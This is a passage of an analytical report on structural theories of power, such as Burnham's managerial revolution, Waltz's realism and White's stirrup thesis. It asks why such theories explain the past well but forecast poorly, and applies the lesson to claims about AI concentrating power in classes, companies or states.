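# Structural theories of AI and power, and why plausible ones may forecast badly

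## What a structural theory of power claims, and how to check it

A structural theory of power predicts who will hold power from lasting features of technology, production or institutions rather than from individuals' choices. A well-known example is James Burnham's 1941 forecast that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. Writers on AI now argue similarly that the cost of building AI, or its capacity to do human work, will determine which class, company or country becomes most powerful. Many of these theories explain the present well, but that is weaker evidence for their forecasts than it seems, because a theory can explain how today's most powerful groups gained power and still be wrong about who will hold it next.

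Research on civil war gives a measure of the gap. In 2003 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published an article, since cited thousands of times, that relates the outbreak of civil wars to features of countries such as income per head. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) used one of the article's statistical models, fitted to data up to 1999, to forecast the next ten years. For each country, the model gives a probability of war that accumulates until a war breaks out. When a probability above 0.5 counted as a prediction of war, the model correctly predicted two of the 33 wars that began between 2000 and 2009, with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 increased the number of correct predictions to 15 but produced 256 false alarms.

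Fearon and Laitin were trying to explain wars, not forecast them, and Ward and colleagues say the result doesn't discredit their work. Ward and colleagues do think it should make researchers slower to claim they know what causes civil war. They don't conclude that prediction is hopeless, because they built other models that forecast conflict month by month with few misses and few false alarms. Still, the problem is common in their field. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) had already complained in *The perils of policy by p-value* that large statistical studies of conflict produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about when fighting would start.

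### Mechanisms and power

A structural theory rests on a mechanism, which is the series of causal steps that the theorist says leads from some cause to a shift of power. Tranow, Becker and Beckers, in *Analyse & Kritik*, describe the study of social mechanisms as unpacking a black box, where the researcher lays out the sequence of activities that links the starting conditions to the outcome. A claim about AI companies might use the following sequence. Training a leading model costs a great deal before the first customer pays anything. A company with more customers spreads that cost over more sales, so it can charge less or spend more on its next model. Rivals fall behind, some leave the market, and the survivor sets terms for everyone who depends on it. Each step is plausible, but a regulator, a cheaper training method or a rival with a rich backer could interrupt any of them.

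Scholars disagree about how far knowing a mechanism helps us predict. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *A plea for mechanisms*, defines mechanisms as recognisable causal patterns "triggered under generally unknown conditions or with indeterminate consequences", and concludes that they let us explain but not predict. On that view, the civil-war result is roughly what one should expect and discredits no one. Ward and colleagues are stricter, because they treat success on new data as a test of whether the explanation was any good. Elster's position suits a historian much better than someone deciding whether to break up an AI company, since that decision depends on what the company will otherwise become.

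In this report, power is an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even against resistance. The definition comes from *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), by the AI governance writers Stead and Hobbs, who adapted it from the sociologist Max Weber. Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Power therefore comes in degrees, and we can assess it by looking at what happens when somebody objects. A company with enormous revenue that gives way whenever its government complains has little power over that government under this definition.

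In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Mann distinguishes the power that some people hold over others from the power that people gain jointly by cooperating. Either can change without the other. AI might greatly increase what humanity as a whole can do, for instance in medicine, without changing who has power over whom. Structural theories of AI are mostly about power over others.

Mann also divides power by its source, and the sociologist Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, gives short definitions of his four kinds:

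- Economic power comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume goods.
- Political power comes from regulating a territory: laying down rules and settling disputes within it.
- Military power is organised physical violence.
- Ideological power comes from organisations that supply meaning, norms and ritual. Stead and Hobbs pair it with what they call epistemic power, control over facts and knowledge, which matters more as people get their information through AI systems.

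Mann separates military from political power, although modern states claim both. Domhoff lists his historical reasons: the earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones did not control every armed force on their territory, and even an army that formally answers to the state usually remains a separate organisation, which makes a coup possible.

One kind of power can turn into another, as when a rich man pays for an army, but it doesn't have to, and many arguments about AI are loose at this step. Evidence that AI will make one company very rich is evidence about economic power. The claim that the company will then buy a legislature, or the obedience of soldiers, is separate and needs its own mechanism. Mann argues more generally that no single source of power can determine the overall structure of a society.

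Stead and Hobbs are similarly cautious about the extreme case. They call AI-driven concentration of power extreme when three conditions hold together: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Unequal access to the best models or chips might satisfy the first condition, but entrenchment requires more. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom could refuse, and Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems could remove that need. A laboratory could build up a large lead without disempowering anyone, and a government could use AI to repress its citizens for ten years and then fall. The framework can be used to classify such scenarios, but it doesn't give their probabilities.

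### Three claims about AI

Current theories differ mainly in whom they expect to win. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's survey of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes versions of all three main answers.

In the class version, AI favours owners over workers. If AI can do most jobs, income moves from wages to the owners of capital, and workers lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.

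In the company version, the advantage goes to whichever developer leads in scale or automates AI research first. That developer's AI systems then help build better ones, and its lead over rivals grows.

The state version applies the same reasoning to countries. A country that hosts or controls the leading AI industry could outgrow the others economically or gain a military lead they cannot counter.

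Hadshar presents these as serious risks but says none of them is inevitable. The loop of AI improving AI might stall, letting laggards catch up. Strong models might become cheap enough to build that the number of leading companies grows, and competition might make these models available to ordinary consumers.

The three versions could all be true at once, for example if one country's richest shareholders own the winning company. But some outcomes would fit one version and contradict another. If a state seizes the leading laboratory, the state theory comes true and the company theory fails. If competition wipes out AI developers' profits, the company theory fails but the class theory may still hold, because the gains could go to the owners of other businesses rather than to workers.

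### The four parts of a forecast

A claim that AI will shift power to somebody combines several predictions, each of which can be right or wrong separately. They cover direction (whether power concentrates or spreads), actor (who gains it), form (the institutions through which they hold it, such as a private monopoly, a ministry or an alliance) and timing (by when the shift happens).

A standard measure of market concentration shows why a theorist can be right about direction and have no idea about the actor. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market. It approaches zero when many small firms share the market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), describes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Take four firms with shares of 40,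 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index is 3,000 whichever firm holds which share, so all 24 ways of assigning the four shares to four named firms give the same result. The largest firm could even swap places with the smallest from one year to the next without changing the index.

Suppose a theorist correctly predicts that this market will consolidate. According to *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's merger guidelines, a merger between firms with shares of *a* and *b* percent raises the index by 2*ab*. If the firm with 40 percent buys the firm with 10, the index rises by 800 to 3,800 and the leader extends its lead. If the firms with 30 and 20 percent merge instead, the index rises by 1,200 to 4,200 and the old leader drops to second place. The forecast of consolidation is right in both cases, but an investor who had bet on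 the leader staying first would lose in the second.

Correctly predicting which firm will lead also doesn't tell a theorist whether concentration will rise or fall. If the leader keeps its 40 percent while six firms with 10 percent each divide the rest, the index is 2,200, well below 3,000, so the market has become less concentrated under the same leader.

The index is even further from measuring form or timing. It treats each firm as independent, so it would stay at 3,000 even if a government could give orders to all four firms and thereby control the whole market. Its value also doesn't indicate when anything will happen.

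Real figures for AI have the same limits. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share alone adds 6,889 points to the index, and the total would be at most 7,178, if a single rival held the remaining 17 percent. The market is extremely concentrated, but the index does not show whether lasting power will go to the company that designs the chips, the laboratories that buy them or the governments that decide where they may be shipped.

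Because the parts are separate, confidence in a whole forecast should be lower than confidence in any one part, though theorists seldom calculate how much lower. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each part, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41 percent sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

International relations supplies a case in which a leading structural theorist separated some of the parts himself. After the Soviet collapse the United States had no equal. Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), argued that such an arrangement is the least durable of all, because a dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and weaker states, worried about what it may do next, try to balance against it. Against the four parts his forecast looks like this:

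| Part | What Waltz predicted in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Direction | Power spreads: a new balance forms |
| Actor | The European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan, or later Russia |
| Form | Rivals build up their own strength or ally with one another |
| Timing | None: the theory "cannot say when" |

Realists had expected NATO to end with the Cold War, but it survived and took in new members. Waltz attributed the mistake to "an underestimation of America's folly" and held that structures "shape and shove" states without determining what they do. That is a fair account of structures, but it makes the forecast of a new balance of power very hard to prove wrong. The list of candidates includes most of the plausible ones, and if no balance has formed, the forecast's defenders can say it is too early.

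Mearsheimer raised a deeper objection in *Reckless States and Realism*. Waltz had said that his theory was meant to explain international outcomes and was poorly suited to explaining what particular states do. Mearsheimer replied that the actions of the great powers largely determine those outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict the actions can hardly predict the outcomes. This does not hold everywhere. An insurer can predict the number of house fires in a city without knowing whose house will burn, because thousands of separate accidents average out. The actions of half a dozen great powers do not average out, and neither do those of half a dozen AI laboratories, where one merger or government order can change the result. Mearsheimer's objection therefore applies more strongly to theories about companies and states than to theories about whole classes, where millions of employers and workers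 make the decisions.

### The choice of cases

The seven cases below run from Burnham in 1941 to current theories about AI companies, governments and owners of capital. In each, a theorist named a mechanism and concluded from it who would gain power, and enough has happened since to check at least part of that conclusion. The sample is not random and includes too many famous misses, because people remember bold forecasts that went wrong and tend to forget sound ones once they seem obvious.

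The distortion can be large. If 20 of 100 structural forecasts failed, and later writers remembered half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they would discuss ten failures and eight successes. Their readers would think that such forecasts usually fail, when the true failure rate is one in five. We can therefore use the seven cases to study how structural forecasts fail, but not to estimate how often they do.

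Selection of this kind can also mislead about causes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and each time reached a different conclusion from the original. David Collier and James Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, add that the problem applies to researchers who study a few cases even if they don't want to generalise. Similarly, if every failed forecast on a list named a particular winner, that wouldn't show that naming one caused the failures, because successful forecasts may have named winners just as often.

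Splitting each forecast into four parts helps somewhat, because it allows a comparison within a single case. If a theorist used the same mechanism to predict both the direction and the actor, and got only the direction right, the fame of the case cannot explain why one part was right and the other wrong. Theories about AI are also harder to judge because most of the outcomes are still undecided at the end of 2026, so any verdict on them can only be interim.

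## Burnham's managerial revolution, 1941

James Burnham put a date on his forecast, and more than eighty years have passed since he made it, so we can say more about it than about most of the theories that follow. Burnham taught philosophy at New York University and belonged to the American Trotskyist movement until he broke with Marxism in 1940. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), he still agreed with his former comrades that capitalism was finished, but he expected managers to replace the capitalists, while they expected workers to. The book made him famous. *Fortune* called it the most debated book published so far that year, according to "The New Elite," a chapter of Byrne's (2025) biography of Burnham.

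### How managers were supposed to take over

In Burnham's theory, production becomes harder to co-ordinate, so owners stop running their companies and control passes to managers, who come to rule through a state that owns industry.

Burnham argued that most industrial jobs had become easier to learn. A general mechanic had once needed years of training, while an assembly-line worker needed a couple of weeks. A few tasks had become much harder, and he thought the decisive one was co-ordination, which meant getting the right materials, machines and workers to the right place at the right moment and in the right numbers. He defined managers as the people who actually direct the technical process of production, whatever its legal or financial form. This definition covers both plant superintendents and heads of government bureaus. He regarded engineers and scientists as highly skilled workers,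 not managers, unless they also directed production.

He made the definition more precise with an imaginary car company, in which he distinguished four groups:

- Managers organise materials, equipment and labour so that cars come off the line.
- Finance-executives, often the best-paid officials, steer the company towards a profit. They set prices, bargain over wages and raw materials, and arrange loans.
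- Finance-capitalists, mostly bankers and big investors, have interests in many companies at once. They may want this one to merge with another, or even to earn less for a while.
- Stockholders legally own most of the shares and do little except collect dividends.

One person can fill all four roles, as Henry Ford once did. Burnham thought that different people were increasingly filling them, and that only the first role was indispensable, since the interest rate on a company's loans doesn't affect how a motor works. Someone has to decide how many cars to make and what kind, but he believed managers could take over that part of the executives' work.

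In the second step, the owners withdraw. Burnham argued that rich families had moved from industry into finance, and then from finance to yachts, casinos and charity. He admitted that statistics on this were hard to get, and relied on the journalist Ferdinand Lundberg's list of America's sixty richest families. He thought it safe to say that most of them no longer had any serious contact with business.

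Burnham had better evidence for the third step. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means had argued, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, that large American companies had separated ownership from control. Shareholders were so numerous and scattered that executives who owned very little stock could choose the board. Burnham reported that 65 percent of the 200 largest non-banking corporations, with 80 percent of their total assets, were under management control in 1929. That is a little generous, since Berle and Means put 44 percent of the companies, with 58 percent of the wealth, under management control in the strict sense. The rest of Burnham's total is companies that someone with a small stake controlled through a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies or non-voting shares.

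Burnham objected that what Berle and Means called management was mostly his second group, the finance-executives, and that they had not studied how far banks controlled these supposedly independent managements. He also rejected the idea that ownership and control can stay separate for long. In his view, owning a factory means deciding who has access to it and receiving favoured treatment when its products are shared out. He thought that whoever controls access will sooner or later take the larger share as well. He compared managers to the mayors of the palace in early medieval France, who began as chief servants, ran the kingdom for generations while the kings reigned in name only, and finally took the crown.

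Burnham said managers would not use their position to get rich and become capitalists themselves, because nobody could build a great fortune any more. He counted only one newcomer to Lundberg's sixty families since the First World War. He expected government to take over the major industries, and by his figures federal investment had come to more than five times private investment over the previous seven or eight years. A state enterprise has no stockholders or financiers, and its executives, with no profit to pursue, merge into the managers. Managers would therefore rule indirectly, by controlling the state that owned the industries.

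This fourth step is much weaker than the other three. If managers already controlled a company like American Telephone and Telegraph, as Burnham believed, they had no obvious need to nationalise it. His main reason for thinking they would was mass unemployment. He claimed that managers could end it within a month by co-ordinating industry as a whole, but only by overriding capitalist property. If nobody ended it, he thought, managers would lose their own privileges too. This argument holds only if the Depression was permanent, and Byrne notes that Burnham thought even total war would not cure it. American unemployment fell below 2 percent by 1944 and stayed below 1930s levels in the decades after the war, with industry still in private hands.

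Critics saw some of these gaps at once. The Trotskyist writer Albert Glotzer (1941) summarised Burnham's case as an argument by elimination: capitalism is doomed and socialism is impossible, so something else must come. Such an argument fails if either of the first two claims is false. Byrne describes two other early reviews. Dwight Macdonald, an editor of *Partisan Review*, complained that the whole book mentioned only one actual manager and no managerial party or programme. The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy attacked one of its main examples, Nazi Germany, where industrialists' profit margins had returned to or passed their pre-Depression level even though the state was supposedly abolishing the capitalists.

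### A deadline and a threshold

Burnham dated the start of the transition, "somewhat arbitrarily", to the First World War and expected it to end about fifty years later, perhaps sooner. Elsewhere in the book he gives 1914 as the starting year, which implies an end by about 1964.

Burnham wrote that the transition would be complete in its fundamentals when governments owned and controlled most of the instruments of production. Individuals would have no direct property rights in major industries, and there would be no capitalists. He estimated that an economy that was 70 or 80 percent state-run would have eliminated capitalism altogether. His forecast therefore has all four parts: power concentrates, managers gain it, they hold it through state ownership, and this happens by the mid-1960s.

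Burnham left one loophole by saying that government control mattered as much as formal ownership, or more. He counted rules on wages, banking and advertising as steps towards managerial society. Ownership can be measured across an economy, but nobody can say when a regulated private industry has become 70 percent state-controlled.

### The wartime forecasts and Orwell's diagnosis

Burnham's predictions about the war could be checked much sooner. George Orwell had taken up Burnham's picture of rival super-states in a 1945 essay on the atomic bomb. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, published in 1946, he worked out when Burnham had made each prediction and compared it with the news at the time. The table follows his account and adds the outcomes.

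| Forecast | When Burnham made it | What was happening | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany will win the war; Britain is "dissolving" | 1940 | Germany had overrun western Europe | Germany surrendered in May 1945 |
| Germany and Japan will remain the centres of great super-states | 1940 | Both were expanding | The Allies defeated and occupied both |
| Germany will not attack the USSR before it has beaten Britain | 1940, and again in *Partisan Review*, May–June 1941 | The Nazi–Soviet pact was in force | Germany attacked on 22 June 1941 |
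| The USSR will break apart | 1940; by late 1941 he wrote as if it had begun | In late 1941 German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow | The USSR survived and took Berlin |
| The USSR will join with Japan to prevent Japan's total defeat | Early 1944 | The two countries had just signed a new treaty | The USSR declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
| The USSR will conquer all of Eurasia | Winter 1944–45 | Soviet armies were advancing fast while the Western Allies had stalled | The Soviet advance in Europe ended in Germany and Austria |

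Orwell concluded that Burnham was each time "predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening". Within five years Burnham had foretold both German rule over Russia and Russian rule over Germany. Orwell blamed this on a worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. He added that people who think this way expect empires and classes to collapse overnight and talk about processes that have barely started as if they were over, so they get the speed of change wrong even when they get the direction right.

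The dates fit the diagnosis well for the last two forecasts and for the late-1941 claim about Russia, but less well for the original claim, in 1940, that the USSR would split, because nobody was attacking it then. Predicting that a trend will continue often works, because most trends do continue from one month to the next, but it doesn't require a theory of history. A structural theory is useful when it helps a forecaster predict that a trend will stop or reverse, and Burnham's didn't help him predict any of the reversals in the table.

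It is also unclear how many of these forecasts came from the theory. Burnham classed both Germany and the USSR as managerial societies, so the theory gave him no basis for predicting which would beat the other. His confidence that Germany would defeat Britain owed more to the theory, since he thought managerial states were more efficient than capitalist ones. Orwell disagreed, arguing that Germany lost largely because it attacked the USSR while Britain was still fighting, a mistake he thought public opinion would have made less likely in a democracy. Germany's defeat is evidence against Burnham's claim about efficiency, but not very strong evidence, because the USSR did much of the fighting. Orwell said that the failed predictions didn't disprove the theory. He found it very plausible as an account of the present, and thought Burnham was more right than wrong about the recent past.

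Some readers had objected before the outcome was known. Mahoney (2025) recalls in *Flawed Prophet* that the French political thinker Raymond Aron criticised Burnham's fatalism in 1943, along with his prediction that a Nazi empire would survive the war. After Orwell attacked him in a newspaper column in January 1944, Burnham conceded that he had failed to foresee the war between Germany and the USSR. But according to Byrne's *Samuel Francis, George Orwell, the Bureaucratic Elite, and Power*, he denied having called totalitarianism unavoidable and said he had called it only probable. His book partly supports him on how certain he was in general. He calls the managerial economy the most probable outcome in one chapter, but says flatly in another that the managers' drive for power "will be successful".

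Orwell's own record is mixed. In the same essay he called capitalism "now obviously doomed" and thought the only open question was whether oligarchy or true democracy would replace it. Britain's Labour government had just nationalised the Bank of England and was about to take over the coal mines. Orwell noticed that free capitalism was still vigorous in the United States, but suspected that American faith in it might not survive the next great crisis. So he had extended the same trend as Burnham. He did better on the USSR, which he said would either democratise or perish, though he set no date. It dissolved 45 years later.

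### What became of managers and owners

For a couple of decades after the war, Burnham's theory seemed right about companies. In *The Big Change*, Allen (1952) described the managements of most large American companies as virtually self-perpetuating. American Telephone and Telegraph had over a million shareholders, none of whom held more than a tenth of one percent of the stock. Allen thought "managementism" was almost a better name for the system than capitalism.

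The economist John Kenneth Galbraith revived the thesis in *The New Industrial State* in 1967, about three years after Burnham's deadline. He called the new rulers the technostructure, meaning the managers, engineers and other specialists whose combined knowledge a large company needs to make decisions. As the economist Joshua Gans summarised the argument on the blog Digitopoly (2017), modern technology needs enormous investment, which only very large companies can make. These companies have too many owners for any of them to be in charge. Their managers dislike risk and have little reason to maximise profit, so they use advertising and government contracts to secure demand for what they already make.

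Galbraith largely kept Burnham's claim that managers would hold power, but he placed them in private companies rather than state-owned ones. By 1967, the American state had not taken over industry, and the people running General Motors did not need it to. They were also closer to Burnham's finance-executives than to his production managers, so the mid-century evidence supports Berle and Means better than it supports Burnham.

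In the 1980s shareholders began to regain control from managers. Investors borrowed heavily to buy companies that they thought were badly run, then replaced the managers or broke the companies up. Boards began paying executives in stock so that they would care about its price. Galbraith had assumed that scattered shareholders would put up with low returns, and Gans thinks this was his central mistake. Private equity firms bought companies and intervened in how they were run, and funds such as BlackRock and Vanguard gathered millions of small holdings into large blocks. Foreign competition, first from Japan, made lazy management more expensive. The trend toward managerial control undermined itself, because the worse managers treated their shareholders, the cheaper the shares became and the more an outsider could gain by buying control.

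Gans also compares the ten most valuable American companies of 1967, which included General Motors, Sears and Kodak, with those of 2017. Only Exxon Mobil appears on both lists, if we count it as the successor to Standard Oil. Five of the 2017 companies (Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook) did not exist in 1967. The managers of 1967 evidently had less control over their companies' future than Galbraith thought.

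These newer companies also contradict one of Burnham's most specific claims, that nobody could build a great new fortune. Their founders became some of the richest people in history by owning shares, and several also kept control. Mark Zuckerberg has well under a fifth of Meta's shares but a majority of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes, a legal device of the kind Berle and Means had catalogued. Burnham called hiring and firing "the very heart" of control over the instruments of production, and by that test Elon Musk controlled Twitter as its owner. He bought the company in October 2022, dismissed its chief executive the same day and cut about half the staff within roughly a week.

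Burnham's forecast of state ownership was even less accurate. Britain's nationalisations after 1945 covered perhaps a fifth of its economy, far below Burnham's 70 percent, and British governments later sold much of what they had nationalised, including British Telecom in 1984 and British Gas in 1986. Russia, his most advanced example, privatised most of its industry in the 1990s. China is the best remaining candidate because the state there can overrule private owners, but private companies account for most of its output, investment and employment, as Milanovic (2024) points out in *James Burnham's managerialism eighty years later*.

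Burnham was wrong about the timing, and about the form almost everywhere outside the communist countries. He was partly right about the actor for a few decades, if executives count as managers. The direction is harder to score. Very large organisations still dominate the economy, and he was right that power within the American government would keep moving from Congress to executive agencies, although that was well under way when he wrote. Power also moved away from owners for about forty years, as he claimed, but that shift then partly reversed.

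Burnham became a conservative and helped found the magazine *National Review* in 1955. Julius Krein, in American Affairs' *James Burnham's Managerial Elite*, reports that Burnham later thought the book contained too many "remnants of Marxism". That concedes a flaw in the reasoning but doesn't show which forecasts he would have withdrawn. He kept his forecast about Congress, whose decline he traced in a 1959 book.

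### The defence

Burnham has had a revival since about 2016, mostly on the American right. Hanania (2024), in *James Burnham Got Almost Everything Wrong*, suspects that Burnham's admirers call him a prophet merely because he wrote about managers and there are now many managers and bureaucrats. Some defences of Burnham are better argued.

Milanovic, an economist who studies inequality, calls the predictions a secondary and rather unimportant part of the book. He takes the key idea to be that a system of state-owned industry and state-approved managers gradually replaces capitalism. This separates the wartime forecasts from the theory, which seems fair because the two were only loosely connected. But he also says that managerialism failed to replace capitalism and that, judged by the world since 1989, Burnham was wrong in practically everything. He still recommends the book, partly because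 it shows how a theory can fit the events of its day and be wrong within five years, and partly because managerialism could become attractive again if capitalism stops delivering growth for the middle class.

Krein goes much further and finds many of the predictions "uncannily prescient". In his reading, Burnham foresaw an economy of large corporations ruled by credentialed managers, who move easily between business and government and answer mainly to one another. He argues that the return of the owners doesn't contradict this, because shareholder power is now managerial power too. The typical shareholder of a large company is a fund manager investing money for another fund manager, who invests it for a pension scheme with its own managers. He concedes that Silicon Valley, with its founder-owners, looks more like old-fashioned capitalism, but argues that it depends on the same managed pools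 of money and poses no real challenge to the system.

Krein's argument has some merit. The people who vote an index fund's shares are investing other people's money, and a nineteenth-century mill owner would not have recognised the arrangement as ownership. But the argument is hard to reconcile with what Burnham wrote. A fund manager directs no production, and in the car company would belong to the third group, the finance-capitalists, whom Burnham expected to disappear. Krein also says that private property would survive under managerialism, whereas Burnham ruled out individual property rights in major industries. Krein can appeal to Burnham's remark that control matters more than formal ownership, but that leaves a much weaker forecast than the one Burnham made.

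Others who praise Burnham's foresight see nearly the opposite of what Krein sees. An essay in the magazine *Commonweal* calls him prescient because money and power are concentrating in an oligarchy. Byrne's *Burnham Today* discusses the Republican politician Vivek Ramaswamy and like-minded writers, who hold that the managers of companies such as Amazon and Google have more power than those companies' wealthy stockholders and chief executives. Burnham cannot have been right in both ways about the same firms. If the very rich are taking over, that counts against his theory, in which managers displace them.

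Burnham's defenders differ on what would count against his theory. For Milanovic, a managerial society requires the state to own most of the means of production and managers to be the dominant class, and the United States is not one because it meets neither condition. It is much harder to tell from Krein's essay what would count against the theory. He treats both Roosevelt's New Deal, which extended the state's role in the economy, and Reagan's programme of tax cuts and deregulation as equal triumphs of managerial society. He does not count stronger shareholders and richer founders against the theory either. Orwell had complained about this habit during the war. The *London Letter* (1945), one of the reports from Britain that he wrote for *Partisan Review*, describes people whose predictions have failed as claiming to be justified and squeezing the facts to fit, including people who had shared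 his own mistaken hopes of a British revolution.

To decide between Krein and his critics, we could count how often the managers of large companies stay when the largest shareholders want them out, and check whether that proportion has risen or fallen since the 1960s. A rise would count for Burnham and a fall against him, provided both sides agreed beforehand whether a fund manager is a manager or an owner.

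Krein suggests that managerial rule may now be in decline, which is his one claim about the future that events could test. Burnham had listed nine signs that capitalism was dying, among them mass unemployment, heavy debt and money that nobody would invest. Krein finds eight of the nine in the present economy and takes them as signs that managerialism is now failing too. The list has a poor record, since Burnham saw all nine signs in 1940 and American capitalism then went through one of the longest booms in its history.

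## Technological determinism: the stirrup, the atomic bomb and the internet

Burnham's theory that modern production would put managers in charge is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes social and political order more than people's choices do. The most famous statement of this view came almost a century before Burnham's book, when Karl Marx wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist".

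The line is doubtful even as history. Many medieval lords owned watermills and charged their tenants to use them, so peasants used hand-mills at home to avoid the fee. In the 1330s the abbot of St Albans in England confiscated his tenants' hand-mills and paved a floor with the stones, which rebels dug up in 1381. But Marx's general idea could still be right even if he chose a bad example.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) divided that idea into two claims and looked for evidence for each. The first is that technology develops in a roughly fixed order, so that no society could reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of this claim, but he thought three facts suggested it. Several inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps from what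 already exists, and scientists can often say in outline what technology will be able to do decades ahead. He also argued that the order should hold because an invention needs industries able to make its parts. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but nobody could build a useful steam engine until ironworkers could cast large cylinders accurately.

Heilbroner's other claim, which is closer to the question of power, is that a technology needs workers with particular skills and a particular kind of supervision. Late medieval craftsmen could work at home, at hours that varied with the season. A steam-driven factory needed workers in one building when the machinery started, and managers to direct them. Heilbroner thought this much was sound, but it doesn't follow that a capitalist must own the factory, since the Soviet Union used much the same machines as the United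 States without private owners. Heilbroner wrote that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager.

Heilbroner also described cases in which the same invention succeeded in one country and failed in another. Manufacturers tried interchangeable parts first in France and then in England, but the method did not last in either country. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He therefore settled for what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism", in which machines strongly influence society but society also decides which machines it develops and uses.

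Heilbroner's forecast for the computer was similarly modest. He couldn't say whether it would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", only that it would bring the technician and the bureaucrat. He was predicting how society would be organized, but not which class would rule it. He was less careful on the last page, where he wrote that society's surrender to market forces was on the wane. Within fifteen years Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had taken office, and governments in much of the world were soon deregulating industries and selling state companies. Like Burnham, Heilbroner had assumed that a trend of his own time would continue.

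### The stirrup and feudalism

The American historian Lynn White made a much bolder argument in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). He claimed that the stirrup had produced feudalism, a word that historians then used for an arrangement in which a lord granted land to a warrior in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. The account in Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, together with White's own text, gives these steps:

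1. The raised front and back of a saddle stop a rider from sliding forwards or backwards. Stirrups brace him sideways as well, so he can hold a lance under his arm and strike with the whole weight of the moving horse.
2. In the 730s Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks, saw what this made possible, and the Franks changed from an army mostly of infantry to one mostly of cavalry.
3. Warhorses, armour and training were expensive. Martel gave his warriors land to pay for them, on condition that they fought for him on horseback.
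4. The grants created a landed class of mounted warriors, and over the next two generations Martel's successors spread the arrangement across much of Europe.

Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the book in a 1963 review article, *Technical Determinism*. Sawyer dealt with the stirrup and Hilton with White's similar argument about the plough. White needed the stirrup to reach the Franks shortly before Martel's reform, and Sawyer thought White had deduced this date from scanty evidence. Sawyer also objected that some peoples had stirrups and did not become feudal. The Anglo-Saxons knew the stirrup but fought on foot against the Normans at Hastings in 1066. Sawyer concluded that the stirrup could not by itself explain the changes it had made possible.

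White's answer to the problem of the Anglo-Saxons was that they used the stirrup without understanding it. He argued that only the Franks, presumably thanks to Martel's genius, had grasped its potential. But this means no case could count against him, because if a people with stirrups became feudal, the stirrup was the cause, and if they didn't, they had failed to understand it. It also makes a single ruler's insight one of the causes, which a structural theory is supposed to avoid.

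Later research has been even harder on the dates. Two articles that appeared in 1970, by Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach, largely demolished White's evidence, and Hemming reports that no historian has since come to his defence. The order of events now looks roughly like this:

- **By the seventh century:** stirrups reach western Europe.
- **732:** Martel's Franks defeat an Arab-led army at the Battle of Tours while fighting on foot.
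- **730s:** White's date for the reform.
- **After about 850:** pictures begin to show stirrups in use in the West, according to the military historian Matthew Bennett.
- **About 1080:** the Bayeux Tapestry shows Norman horsemen with stirrups, but many of them are throwing their lances or stabbing overhand.
- **Twelfth century:** the charge with the lance held under the arm becomes common.

Experiments have also weakened the first step, about the physics. Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman cavalry saddle, which has four horns that grip the rider, and the historian and horsewoman Ann Hyland tried one on her own horse. They found that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured how much energy a rider could deliver with a lance. Stirrups added less than 30 percent, whereas the war saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth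 century doubled it. If a harder blow from horseback could reorganise society, the lance rest should have caused a greater upheaval than the stirrup, but nobody has claimed that it did.

White started from an outcome he already knew, feudalism among the Franks, and looked for a cause that would lead to it. Almost any writer with enough historical knowledge can build a plausible causal chain to a known outcome, so reaching that outcome is no evidence that the chain is true. To test the mechanism, White would have had to start from the stirrup. He could have listed the societies that acquired it, including China and India, which had it long before the Franks, and asked how many then gave land to cavalrymen in return for service. He could also have asked whether such grants ever came before the stirrup. Historians now think that landholding and lordship were changing both before and after the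 stirrup arrived.

People still repeat the argument even though it has been refuted. Hemming quotes a version very close to White's from the 2021 edition of a respected undergraduate textbook. White was in places more careful than the people who repeat him. The newsletter Tedium (2022) quotes him as saying that the stirrup made a new kind of attack possible "although it did not demand" it, and elsewhere he wrote that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to enter.

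### Orwell on the atomic bomb

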